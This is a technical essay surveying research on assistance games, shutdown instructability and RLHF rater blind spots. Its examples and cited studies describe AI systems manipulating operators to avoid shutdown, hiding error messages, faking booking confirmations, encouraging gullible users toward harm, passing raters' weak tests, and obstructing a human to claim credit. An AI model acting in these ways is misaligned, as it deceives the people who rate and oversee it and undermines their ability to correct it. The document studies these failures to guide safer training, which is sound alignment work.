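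Some doubt about the operator changes this a great deal. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to her being forward and 1 − p to her being backward. Her request doesn't help it decide between them, because a manipulated operator of either kind is equally likely to name each of the three options. If it manipulates her and corrects for a forward shift, it expects

p × (2/3)(1 + ε) − (1 − p) × (2/3)(1 − ε) = (2/3)(2p − 1 + ε)

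This is more than 2/3 only if p is above 1 − ε/2. With a bonus of 0.1, the assistant has to be more than 95% sure that she is forward, and with a bonus of 0.01, more than 99.5% sure. If it is 80% sure and the bonus is 0.1, manipulating her is worth 0.47 and leaving her alone is worth 0.67.

Carey and Everitt overstate their result when they write that the assistant will manipulate the operator and decode her request according to whichever model has the greater prior probability. Their policy also has the assistant switch off whenever the likelier model implies that she wants this, but with a larger bonus the assistant may prefer to gamble on a task instead. The full policy can be best only if the assistant is at least 75% sure which model of the operator is right, and near that threshold it is best only if the bonus is about 0.5.

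A bonus ε above 2/3 creates a different problem, because the assistant then manipulates the operator even when it thinks the two kinds are equally likely. It does one task or the other regardless of what she asks for, and never switches itself off, although a third of operators want it to. This isn't due to an error in its model, since with a bonus that large the operator is better off on average, by her own utility function, than if the assistant had left her alone.

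For small bonuses, the example depends on near-certainty about how people react to manipulation. Designers get this near-certainty by default if they fix one human model and leave only θ uncertain. A prior spread over several reactions would be safer, even if it didn't include the true one. For example, with a bonus of 0.1, an assistant that assigns equal probability to forward and backward operators will leave the operator alone and earn 2/3, even if manipulation would have affected her in some third way.

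### Leaving her alone and doing as she asks

Carey and Everitt's alternative is the policy that doesn't manipulate the operator and follows her request. It belongs to a class of policies that they call shutdown instructable, which meet three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The assistant shuts down whenever the human asks it to, including in situations where she would not in fact have asked.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows and what the assistant will do, letting it continue would be worse for her on average than shutting it down.
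- **Caution.** Shutting the assistant down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0, so it can't protect itself by making itself indispensable.

Any policy that meets all three conditions has an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient assistant complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the assistant had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

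Manipulating and decoding fails the first condition even when the assistant is right about the operator. When a forward operator asks the assistant to switch off, it does task 2 because it is sure that she wants task 2. Uncertainty about what people want is supposed to give an assistant a reason to defer to them, and here the assumed shift has removed that uncertainty. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant that shuts down whenever it should will also obey if a request for shutdown always leaves it thinking that the operator might really want it off, and if some further conditions hold. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes earlier work in which Carey found that the incentive to follow shutdown instructions can fail when the assistant's model is wrong.

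When the assistant is wrong, vigilance fails as well. A backward operator who wants it off asks for task 2 after being manipulated, and it does task 1. Another backward operator, who wants task 1, asks it to switch off, and it does task 2. Each of these cases contributes half of the loss, so half comes from an operator who failed to ask for shutdown and half from an assistant that ignored her when she did. (Carey and Everitt state that the operator is vigilant in both models under either decoding rule. By their definition this is true with the printed bonus of 1, when no outcome is worse than shutdown, but not with the small bonus that their results require.)

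If the bonus ε is small, following unmanipulated requests protects the assistant against misjudging the operator and gives up little when its model is right. The loss in that case is 2ε/3, or 0.07 with a bonus of 0.1. With the printed bonus of 1, the assistant would lose half of the 4/3 it could earn. The policy also relies on unmanipulated operators asking for what they want. If they named each of the two wrong options 10% of the time, following their requests would earn 0.4 instead of 0.67.

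Manipulation may also do harm that the payoffs in this example leave out. In a simpler example from the same paper, a chatbot manipulates a user and then does the opposite of what she asks, which is what she wanted all along. Carey and Everitt point out that if she came to care only about being obeyed, she would get −1 from this chatbot, even though it had read her wishes correctly, and 0 from shutting it down.

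### Who checks that she is vigilant?

To get such policies in general, Carey and Everitt propose that the assistant maximize its reward subject to the three conditions. In the example with three options, obedience alone would keep the assistant that is sure the operator is forward from manipulating her. If it had to switch off whenever she asked, it could no longer serve a manipulated operator who wants task 2. Manipulation would then be worth at most (1 + ε)/3, or 0.37, so the assistant would do better to leave her alone. Designers can check obedience without knowing what the operator wants, but they must define shutdown, which is harder for a system that runs a power grid or has delegated its work to other agents.

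Obedience doesn't stop an assistant from manipulating the operator if it thinks manipulation has no effect on her requests. It would manipulate her, do what she asked, and expect to earn 0.73. If she is actually forward, she asks for task 1 when she wants the assistant off and for task 2 when she wants task 1, so the assistant earns −0.6 by obeying her. The vigilance condition should rule this out, because she doesn't say so when she wants the assistant off. But someone has to work out whether she would stay vigilant after being manipulated, and if the assistant does this with its own model, it will conclude that she would.

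Carey and Everitt acknowledge a related difficulty. Vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could simply have the assistant maximize it. They suggest approximations that need less knowledge, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, training the assistant to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools that detect lying. They also expect some existing methods to fall short, because their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1.

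## A human who sees less than the assistant assumes

An assistant can misread people without manipulating them. When the cleaning robot takes its owner's thanks as proof that she doesn't mind dust under the couch, it wrongly assumes that she saw the dust. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same mistake in RLHF, which in its standard form assumes throughout training that the raters saw everything that happened.

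### Comparisons as actions in an assistance game

In a simple form of RLHF, a rater compares two runs of a system and picks the better one. A run is a sequence of states s, and its return G(s) is the total reward along it. The standard model of her choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)])

Lang and colleagues note that RLHF can be seen as a special case of an assistance game. The rater's choices are her actions, the reward behind G is the θ that only she knows, and the formula is the human model. She makes all her choices first, and the assistant then acts on what it has learned. If the formula is true, the assistant can learn the return of every run from enough comparisons, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

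The formula is false if she judges the runs by a log file, or by a video shot from one angle. She then sees an observation o and has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues describe her guess as a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the observation, and they assume that she compares averages:

value of o to her = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

A system that models the human as having seen the whole run will treat her estimate of the run's value as its true value. If each run always produces the same observation, training then maximizes the average return a policy appears to her to have, J_obs, which may differ from its true average return, J.

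The two are equal for every policy if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the runs and reasons perfectly about it. Nearly the same condition kept the owner's beliefs calibrated when her assistant wrote "done" every night. Raters seldom meet this condition, and the policy keeps changing during training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Some runs look better than they are, and others look worse. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's runs, counting the others as zero, and let E⁻ be the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

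J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training arrives at a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The trained policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both.

In the first outcome, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy more and its apparent return is higher. In the second, which they call overjustification, she underestimates the policy less but its true return is lower. Their main theorem is that a policy trained this way must show at least one of the two.

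Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, so it isn't dishonest, but she gives up more for the information than it is worth to her. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor reporting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough, so they never discuss what to do next.

### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, and a rater judges it by the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10, but a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can add a few characters to the command that discard any error messages, while a success still appears in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater minds the hiding. If the log reports only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there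 or hidden a failure, and the rater gives the second possibility a probability of p_H.

Suppose that r is 1, that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that p_H is 0.5:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater values a visible failure at −4, counting the drivers, and a log that mentions only the drivers at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding the error after a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2. This leads to deceptive inflation, because training selects the policy that hides errors and the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average.

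In general, hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever p_H(5 + r) is less than 5. With r = 1, the rater would prevent this only if she were more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If she minded hiding much more, with r = 5, she would need to be only more than 50% sure.

The rater in the table may have a calibrated belief when training begins. If two thirds of agents hide errors and the rest stop after the drivers, half of the logs that mention only the drivers conceal a failure, so her 50% is right. But training turns all the agents into ones that hide errors, and her 50% becomes wrong because every such log then conceals a failure. If she knew this, she would value hiding at 3, its true value, and logging would score higher.

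These numbers imply that, up to a constant, the system infers a reward in which CUDA adds 13, a visible failure subtracts 2, and a hidden failure subtracts nothing. In the true reward, CUDA adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The inferred reward predicts all of the rater's comparisons exactly, so collecting more of them would never reveal the mistake.

An assistant that keeps a probability for each possible goal would go wrong in the same way. Suppose it assumes that the rater sees everything and that β = 1, and considers two hypotheses: that a hidden failure is worse for her than a visible one by 1, which is true, and that it is better by 2, which is false. She picks the hidden failure in 88% of comparisons between the two logs. If she picks it in nine out of ten comparisons, the odds of the false hypothesis rise by a factor of about 7,000.

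The assistant then hides errors because it thinks the human prefers that. It can form this belief just from seeing her reactions to some runs in which errors happened to be hidden. It isn't seeking her approval, and it can't be planning to fool her, because it believes she sees every error anyway. As Christiano argued, a coherent Bayesian of this kind also has no reason to hide errors to change what it learns. But she ends up with the same false beliefs as if it had set out to deceive her.

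### Raters who are too suspicious or too trusting

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. Suppose that the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time and that the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best choice and is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail only to avoid being suspected of having tried and hidden the failure.

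Here no level of suspicion makes training select the best policy. If the agent tries CUDA and hides errors, a failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success looks much better. Trying CUDA with errors hidden therefore looks better than stopping whenever it has some chance of success.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the default log shows only errors, so a quiet success looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can prove it succeeded by printing a long log, but the rater finds this a nuisance, which lowers her payoff by 1. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, stopping is worth 1 on average, the quiet installation 3 and the verbose one 2.5.

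A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success will value a log that mentions only Python at 5.5. Training then teaches the agent to stop after Python and leave her to assume that NumPy is there. If she is only 10% sure, she values that log at 1.5, and training selects the verbose installation. Training switches from the verbose installation to stopping when her confidence passes 30%. It never selects the quiet installation, which looks the same to her as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

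Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating the rater, learning a reward from her choices, and computing the best policy for that reward. The results matched the theory exactly in the CUDA example and nearly everywhere in the NumPy example.

### Language models trained on what people approved

Two experiments from 2024 found that language models learned to appear better than they were. Neither system contained an explicit model of the human, so the experiments show what happens when training treats feedback as accurate and do not test an assistance game.

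The study by Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. The judges were 35 people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience. They assessed 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct assessments.

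For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they first observed that the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, although a correct program had to pass every test for the problem, an average of 34.

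| | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The approval rate minus the rate of correct answers equals the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, minus the share that were right but rejected. Approval rose while correctness barely did, so the judges must have accepted more wrong answers, rejected fewer right ones, or both. They did accept more of the wrong answers.

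The trained models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write programs that passed the judges' own tests while failing others. The programs also became harder to read. The judges could see the whole passage or program but lacked the time to take it in. To interpret their approval, an assistant would have needed to model what they had understood, not just what was on their screens.

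Hidden events play a more direct part in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, repeatedly collecting new conversations between the latest version of the model and other language models playing the users. Each conversation involved therapy, booking a trip, advice about risky behavior, or politics.

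In the booking conversations, the model called a booking tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The model had been trained for safety and at first behaved well almost always in this setting, but it learned these habits within a few rounds.

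The best-known result comes from the therapy conversations, where users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence. Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded this encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving the others proper advice. The cues were fairly strong, since the researchers had written some sign of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot into each gameable user's background. But someone checking a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behavior.

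Two countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how many real people would respond like this. Both studies also used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the assistants of late 2026, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current products. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because it results from imperfect feedback rather than the particular algorithm.

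### Modeling what the rater believed

The obvious repair is to put the rater's belief B(s | o) into the human model. Lang and colleagues find that if the system knows B exactly and has unlimited data, her comparisons determine the average return under B for each observation, up to a constant. Return functions with the same averages produce the same choices, so no learning method can tell them apart from her choices alone. The paper calls what remains undetermined the ambiguity.

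In the NumPy example, a log that mentions only Python could come from stopping or from a quiet success, but the system can still calculate what each is worth. It can get the value of stopping, which is 1, from runs that the rater sees clearly, because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states. If she gives quiet success a probability of 10%, she values the log at 1.5. Stopping accounts for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the remaining 0.6 must come from the 10% chance of success, so a quiet success is worth 6. The system can therefore identify the quiet installation as the best option.

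Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The rater's choices therefore show only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks they are equally likely, her choices fit CUDA being worth 10 in both cases, but they also fit it being worth nothing when errors are logged and 20 when they are discarded. A system that settles on the second answer will hide errors even though its model of her beliefs is perfect.

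Simulations in four settings, two from each example, reflect this. The standard method never learned the best policy. Modeling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three settings, but in the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting too.

Correct beliefs about what the rater can see can even make matters worse. Suppose that options a and b look identical and are worth 1 each, while c looks different and is worth 2. A system that takes the rater's choices at face value picks c. A system that knows she can't tell a from b can also fit her choices with values of 5 for a and −3 for b, and if it settles on these, it picks a. An assistant that averages over all the rewards it considers possible values a and b at 1 each and picks c, if its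 prior treats a and b alike. But if its prior is biased towards a, the rater's comparisons won't correct it, because she can't tell a from b.

Random noise in what the rater sees does less damage than a blind spot. In another of the paper's examples, option a is worth −1 and option b is worth 2, and she identifies each correctly two times out of three. With β = 1, she picks b over a about 58% of the time, compared with 95% if she could see perfectly. A system that ignores the noise will infer only a slight preference but still rank the options correctly. A system that knows the noise rates can recover the full difference of 3 in value without knowing what she saw on any occasion.

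### Small errors about her beliefs

No designer will know a rater's beliefs exactly. For cases with no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error about them leads to a small error about the return:

‖inferred G − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

ρ is an upper bound on the error in the assumed beliefs, and Q is a number that depends only on the true beliefs. The error in any policy's value has the same bound. The policy that seems best is therefore worse than the best policy by at most twice this bound.

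Q can be large, and it is largest when quite different rewards would lead the rater to give nearly the same feedback. In the NumPy example, the suspicious rater gives quiet success a probability of 10%. If the system assumes she gives it 12%, it values a quiet success at 5.2 instead of 6 and still chooses the quiet installation. If it assumes 15%, it values a quiet success at 4.3 and switches to the verbose installation. An error of five percentage points is enough to change its choice because it has to infer the value of quiet success from her choices, which that possibility hardly affects. With the trusting rater, who gives quiet success a probability of 90%, the system would choose correctly whatever probability above zero it assumed.

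If the rater missed something important, assuming she saw everything is not a small error, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover ambiguous cases, where even a perfect model of her beliefs may not be enough.

### Beliefs about features

In the theory so far, the rater assigns a probability to every possible run, which nobody reading a log does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. A run's return is a weighted sum of its true features. The rater's score applies the same weights to the features she believes are there.

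Suppose a human gives a program 3 points because it is valid, but misses a security hole in it. If she never notices a hole in any program, her scores don't show how she feels about holes, and a system could conclude that she likes them. But suppose she spots a hole in another valid program and gives it −2. A system that knows what she noticed each time can infer that a hole lowers her score by 5 points. It can then correct the first program's score from 3 to −2.

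Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Suppose the system knows the features and the rater's beliefs about them. Her scores then determine the return whenever the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features she believes she saw in some set of observations. She can therefore misjudge many runs as long as the observations are varied enough. In particular, she has to notice every kind of problem at least once.

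The system also doesn't need her exact list of features. It can use a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the true one allows. If the scores leave no ambiguity under the broader model, the system infers the correct return. Such a model is not misspecified in the strict sense used earlier, because one of its settings is true.

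But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an example in which a robot hand on a two-by-two grid should press a button. The rater watches from one side and can't see how far away things are. Her feedback is enough to determine the reward if the system knows that rotating or reflecting the scene makes no difference to her. But if the system allows a different reward for each mirror image, it can't tell some of them apart.

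They suggest building a covering model from a large language model, whose internal activity may represent most of the features people care about. The hard part is making the model represent what the rater believed, including her mistakes. They propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model. They describe this as the most speculative part of the plan, and they did not test it.

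A simpler version may be enough when the rater's only problem is missing information. Designers could train the reward model on exactly what the rater saw, and show it full runs only when it scores new behavior. In the hidden-error example, the reward model would then learn from the same incomplete log as the rater, so it would have no reason to infer that she approves of discarded error messages. Whether it would score the full runs correctly depends on how well it generalizes. Lang and Forré's guarantee requires a model that covers the true one exactly, and they leave approximate models to future work.

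## A Minecraft building assistant trained against a learned human model

The games so far have had few possible goals, and most have used a short formula for the human's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the framework on a far larger problem, with a human model learned from recordings of people. Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks.

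### Predicting the plan and the player

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The reward parameters θ are a complete plan of the house, which only the human sees. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. An action that brings the grid one block closer to the plan earns both of them 1, and an action that takes it one block further away costs both of them 1. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the text is clear.)

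Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a simulated human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, but the best of many variants built only 7% of the house. Most of the blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant soon learned to place almost none.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and sees the whole board. The building assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or how much reward a block will earn, so its network has to predict both. From the history of play, the network produces:

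- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- for every cell, the probability of each kind of block in the plan;
- a probability for each action the human might take next.

To choose a move, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game. At each step of a simulation, it tries a promising action, draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities, and works out the resulting grid. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it would consider likely if the human had taken that action. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it has not examined before, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward. Over many simulations, it tries actions that have led to good results more often, and it favors the most-tried actions when choosing its actual move.

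The network learns from games with the simulated human. Because the designers chose the house, they can train it to predict the actual plan and the reward the players earned. In the first test, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without search, using only the network's action probabilities, so search seems to matter mainly during training.

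### Eight simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained to earn as much reward as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model also had some randomness, to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three others were networks trained to predict a person's next action, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The last three models used piKL, which searches among an imitation model's suggested actions for ones that earn more reward.

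They scored the models by cross entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model gave to what a real person did next. Lower is better. They also measured how quickly each model built houses alone:

| Human model | Cross entropy with people playing alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% |
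| Best piKL model | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. The game has a little over 20,000 actions, so picking one uniformly at random would predict people better than the PPO model does. This counts against Boltzmann rationality as a model of people building houses, although the paper gives only one setting for the randomness, and another might have fitted better.

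The imitation model, by contrast, makes small errors that accumulate over a long game, and it builds much more slowly than people do. The piKL model predicts people nearly as well as the imitation model and builds at about human pace. The researchers used a single setting to balance prediction against building speed. When they gave reward more weight, the model finished 82% of the house in ten minutes but predicted people less accurately, with cross entropy rising to 2.28.

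Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best. So a poor human model made the assistant less helpful, as the theory would suggest. The tests did not measure whether it also changed how the assistant gathered evidence. The researchers used the piKL model based on all 18 sessions for the rest of the work.

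This model also makes the questionable assumption, when it plans, that the assistant will do nothing, so its search places no value on what the assistant might learn from an action. The imitation part learned from people who had help, though, and may have picked up some of how they adapt to a partner. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show in a smaller block-building game that if an assistant assumes the human acts as though she were alone, she may have no move that can correct the assistant.

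### Sixteen people building houses

Sixteen people then played with the assistant in Minecraft itself. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with a fine-tuned assistant and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which helper they had. The fine-tuned assistant's training was meant to resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. It first learned to predict 10,000 games played by a simulated human, and then to imitate a human helper.

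On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 ± 0.4, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 ± 0.3 and the human expert at 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% confidence intervals). The gap between the two AI assistants is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game, the assistant had built the walls a block too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

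A human model based on five people was good enough to train an assistant that helped sixteen others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant with RLHF for comparison, partly because it is hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The study therefore can't show whether an assistance game produces a more honest assistant than RLHF.

The assistant has little opportunity to deceive in this game. It can't send messages, and in the formal game both players see the whole grid and each other's actions, so no action counts as observation interference. The researchers didn't score deception either. Their questionnaire covered matters such as helpfulness and whether the assistant understood the participant's intentions. Their claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception relies on the argument from the true reward, which their experiment doesn't test.

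Real players see less than the formal game assumes. A player sees only what is in front of her, while the simulated human receives the contents of every cell and no information about which way it is facing. If the assistant puts a wrong block behind a wall, the simulated human may remove it sooner than a real player would. When a real player leaves the block because she hasn't seen it, the assistant could conclude that it belongs there, much as the cleaning robot misread its owner's thanks. The imitation model may have learned some of this from the recordings, since the people in them would also have overlooked blocks. The effect is probably small when the player has a blueprint on her screen, but it would not show up in the published measures.

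### Credit for its own blocks only

To make learning easier for PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Much of the shared reward depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard for PPO to isolate the effect of the assistant's. They warn in a footnote that the change could be dangerous, because the assistant might then prevent the human from acting so that it can take her actions itself.

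Suppose the player would place 60 correct blocks in the time available and the assistant would place 40. The assistant could instead get in her way, so that she places only 20 and it places 50. This would lower the shared reward from 100 to 70 but raise the reward for the assistant's own actions from 40 to 50. An assistant that maximizes the second reward will obstruct her even if its model of her is perfect.

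The warning applies only to the PPO baseline, because AssistanceZero uses the shared reward. The results also show no sign of obstruction. The simulated human finished 74% of the house with the best PPO assistant, which had the altered reward, and 71% alone. The completion rate matters because the main measure of help, a drop in the number of human actions, could also result from the assistant blocking the human. Designers can easily lose the shared payoff that the honesty argument depends on, and here they gave it up because the true reward was too noisy to learn from.

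### When only one prediction improves

AssistanceZero predicts what the human will do separately from what she wants, so it could in principle have the fault that Taylor described, in which an assistant predicts people accurately but misinterprets them. If the two predictions agree, they conserve expected evidence. The training objective has a separate term for each prediction and none that makes them agree. But both predictions are trained on the same games with the same simulated human, so they would agree if each were perfect.

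The predictions are approximate. The plan prediction tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty to keep it from shifting too much. The search favors high-scoring actions, so it tends to select ones that prediction errors make look better than they are. Training works against this, because the assistant tries such actions on the simulated human and the network then learns from the true reward. The search also scores each of the assistant's own blocks with the plan prediction from before the imagined human action. Laidlaw and colleagues did this to reduce noise, but it also prevents that action from raising the block's score. The action can still raise the scores of blocks the assistant places later in the search.

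The greater risk comes after training, when the assistant works with real users. It can observe what they do but usually not what they want, so its action predictions are easy to keep improving, while its plan predictions still reflect the simulated human.

To see what this could do, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the plan includes a row of ten blocks. It can place one block and see whether the player removes it. The simulated human always leaves a correct block and removes a wrong one 90% of the time. If the block stays, the assistant becomes 91% sure of the row, and the other nine blocks together look worth 7.4. It expects the block to stay 55% of the time, so the test looks worth 4.05, leaving aside the reward for the first block. Waiting for the player to start the row herself would show for certain whether the row is in the plan. That is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5,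 so the assistant waits.

Real players are busy elsewhere and remove a wrong block only 30% of the time. If the designers retrain only the action prediction on them, the assistant will correctly expect the block to stay 85% of the time, but will still become 91% sure of the row if the block stays. The test now looks worth 6.3, more than the assistant would expect if it could see the plan, but is actually worth 1.35. The assistant will place the block instead of waiting, because it expects players to leave the block there and expects to take this as approval. Before the update, its model of the players was wrong, but it had no reason to steer the evidence this way.

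If the designers updated both predictions, the assistant would estimate the test's value at 1.35 and wait. They could update both by improving the simulated human and then retraining the whole network with it. This requires some recordings of people whose goals are known, which were easy to get in Minecraft because the researchers assigned the houses.

*Introducing BlockAssist*, from the distributed machine learning company Gensyn, describes a public demonstration that followed the AssistanceZero design and retrained the assistant on recordings of each user's play. Users had a set structure to build, so the recordings could in principle have improved both predictions. Gensyn no longer maintains the project, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

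### A simulated user and a judge who knows the task

In the proposal for language models, messages replace the blocks. The simulated user has a written task, which serves as θ and which the judge also reads. Designers could fine-tune the simulated user on real conversations. The assistant would be rewarded at the end of a whole conversation, which would give it a reason to ask questions early. For programming, the task could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

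The judge is meant to ensure that fooling the simulated user earns no reward. But the true reward depends on the state of the world as well as on θ, and a judge who knows the task may not know that state. A judge who read only the messages would have believed the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. To catch them, the judge would also need to see the tools' output, and perhaps check the bookings directly. Hidden tests avoid this problem for programs, but only for the faults they cover.

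The judge can also be wrong about what it does see. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that an assistant may learn to exploit a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. The assistant would then be seeking approval again, though from a better-informed judge.

Their experiment is close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. They took users' aims from real conversations with chatbots and gave each aim to a simulated user and to two judges, but not to the assistant, a small model with three billion parameters. One simulated user was a language model told to play the part. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on what real users had written. The judges' average scores, out of 100, were:

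| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-player raised the score by 20 points in conversations with the role-player, but by only 12 with the more realistic user. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people use pairs of assistants for writing tasks and choose the better response at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58% of the time. Using a larger model to simulate the user helped significantly only when that model was fine-tuned. As in Minecraft, the human models learned from real behavior produced the better assistants.

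The study did not measure deception, and its final test was which response people preferred. Suh and colleagues also point out that as the assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations toward situations where the simulated user no longer behaves like a person, and exploit its errors. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human data as the assistant changes.

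Role-playing models also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. An assistant trained with them would get little practice in interpreting complaints.

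Some later work drops the separate judge. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants rewarded by the simulated user did better on a benchmark of real tasks than assistants rewarded by an external judge, and needed much less computation to train. The benchmark doesn't test honesty, and this design brings back the incentive the judge was supposed to remove, since an assistant that fools the simulated user gets the reward. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* presents a programming assistant as an assistance game in which the assistant learns from the lines a user keeps or deletes, but a user will also keep lines with bugs she hasn't noticed.

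In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, without inferring a reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. Such an assistant has less reason to obstruct the user, but it lacks the true reward that the honesty argument depends on.

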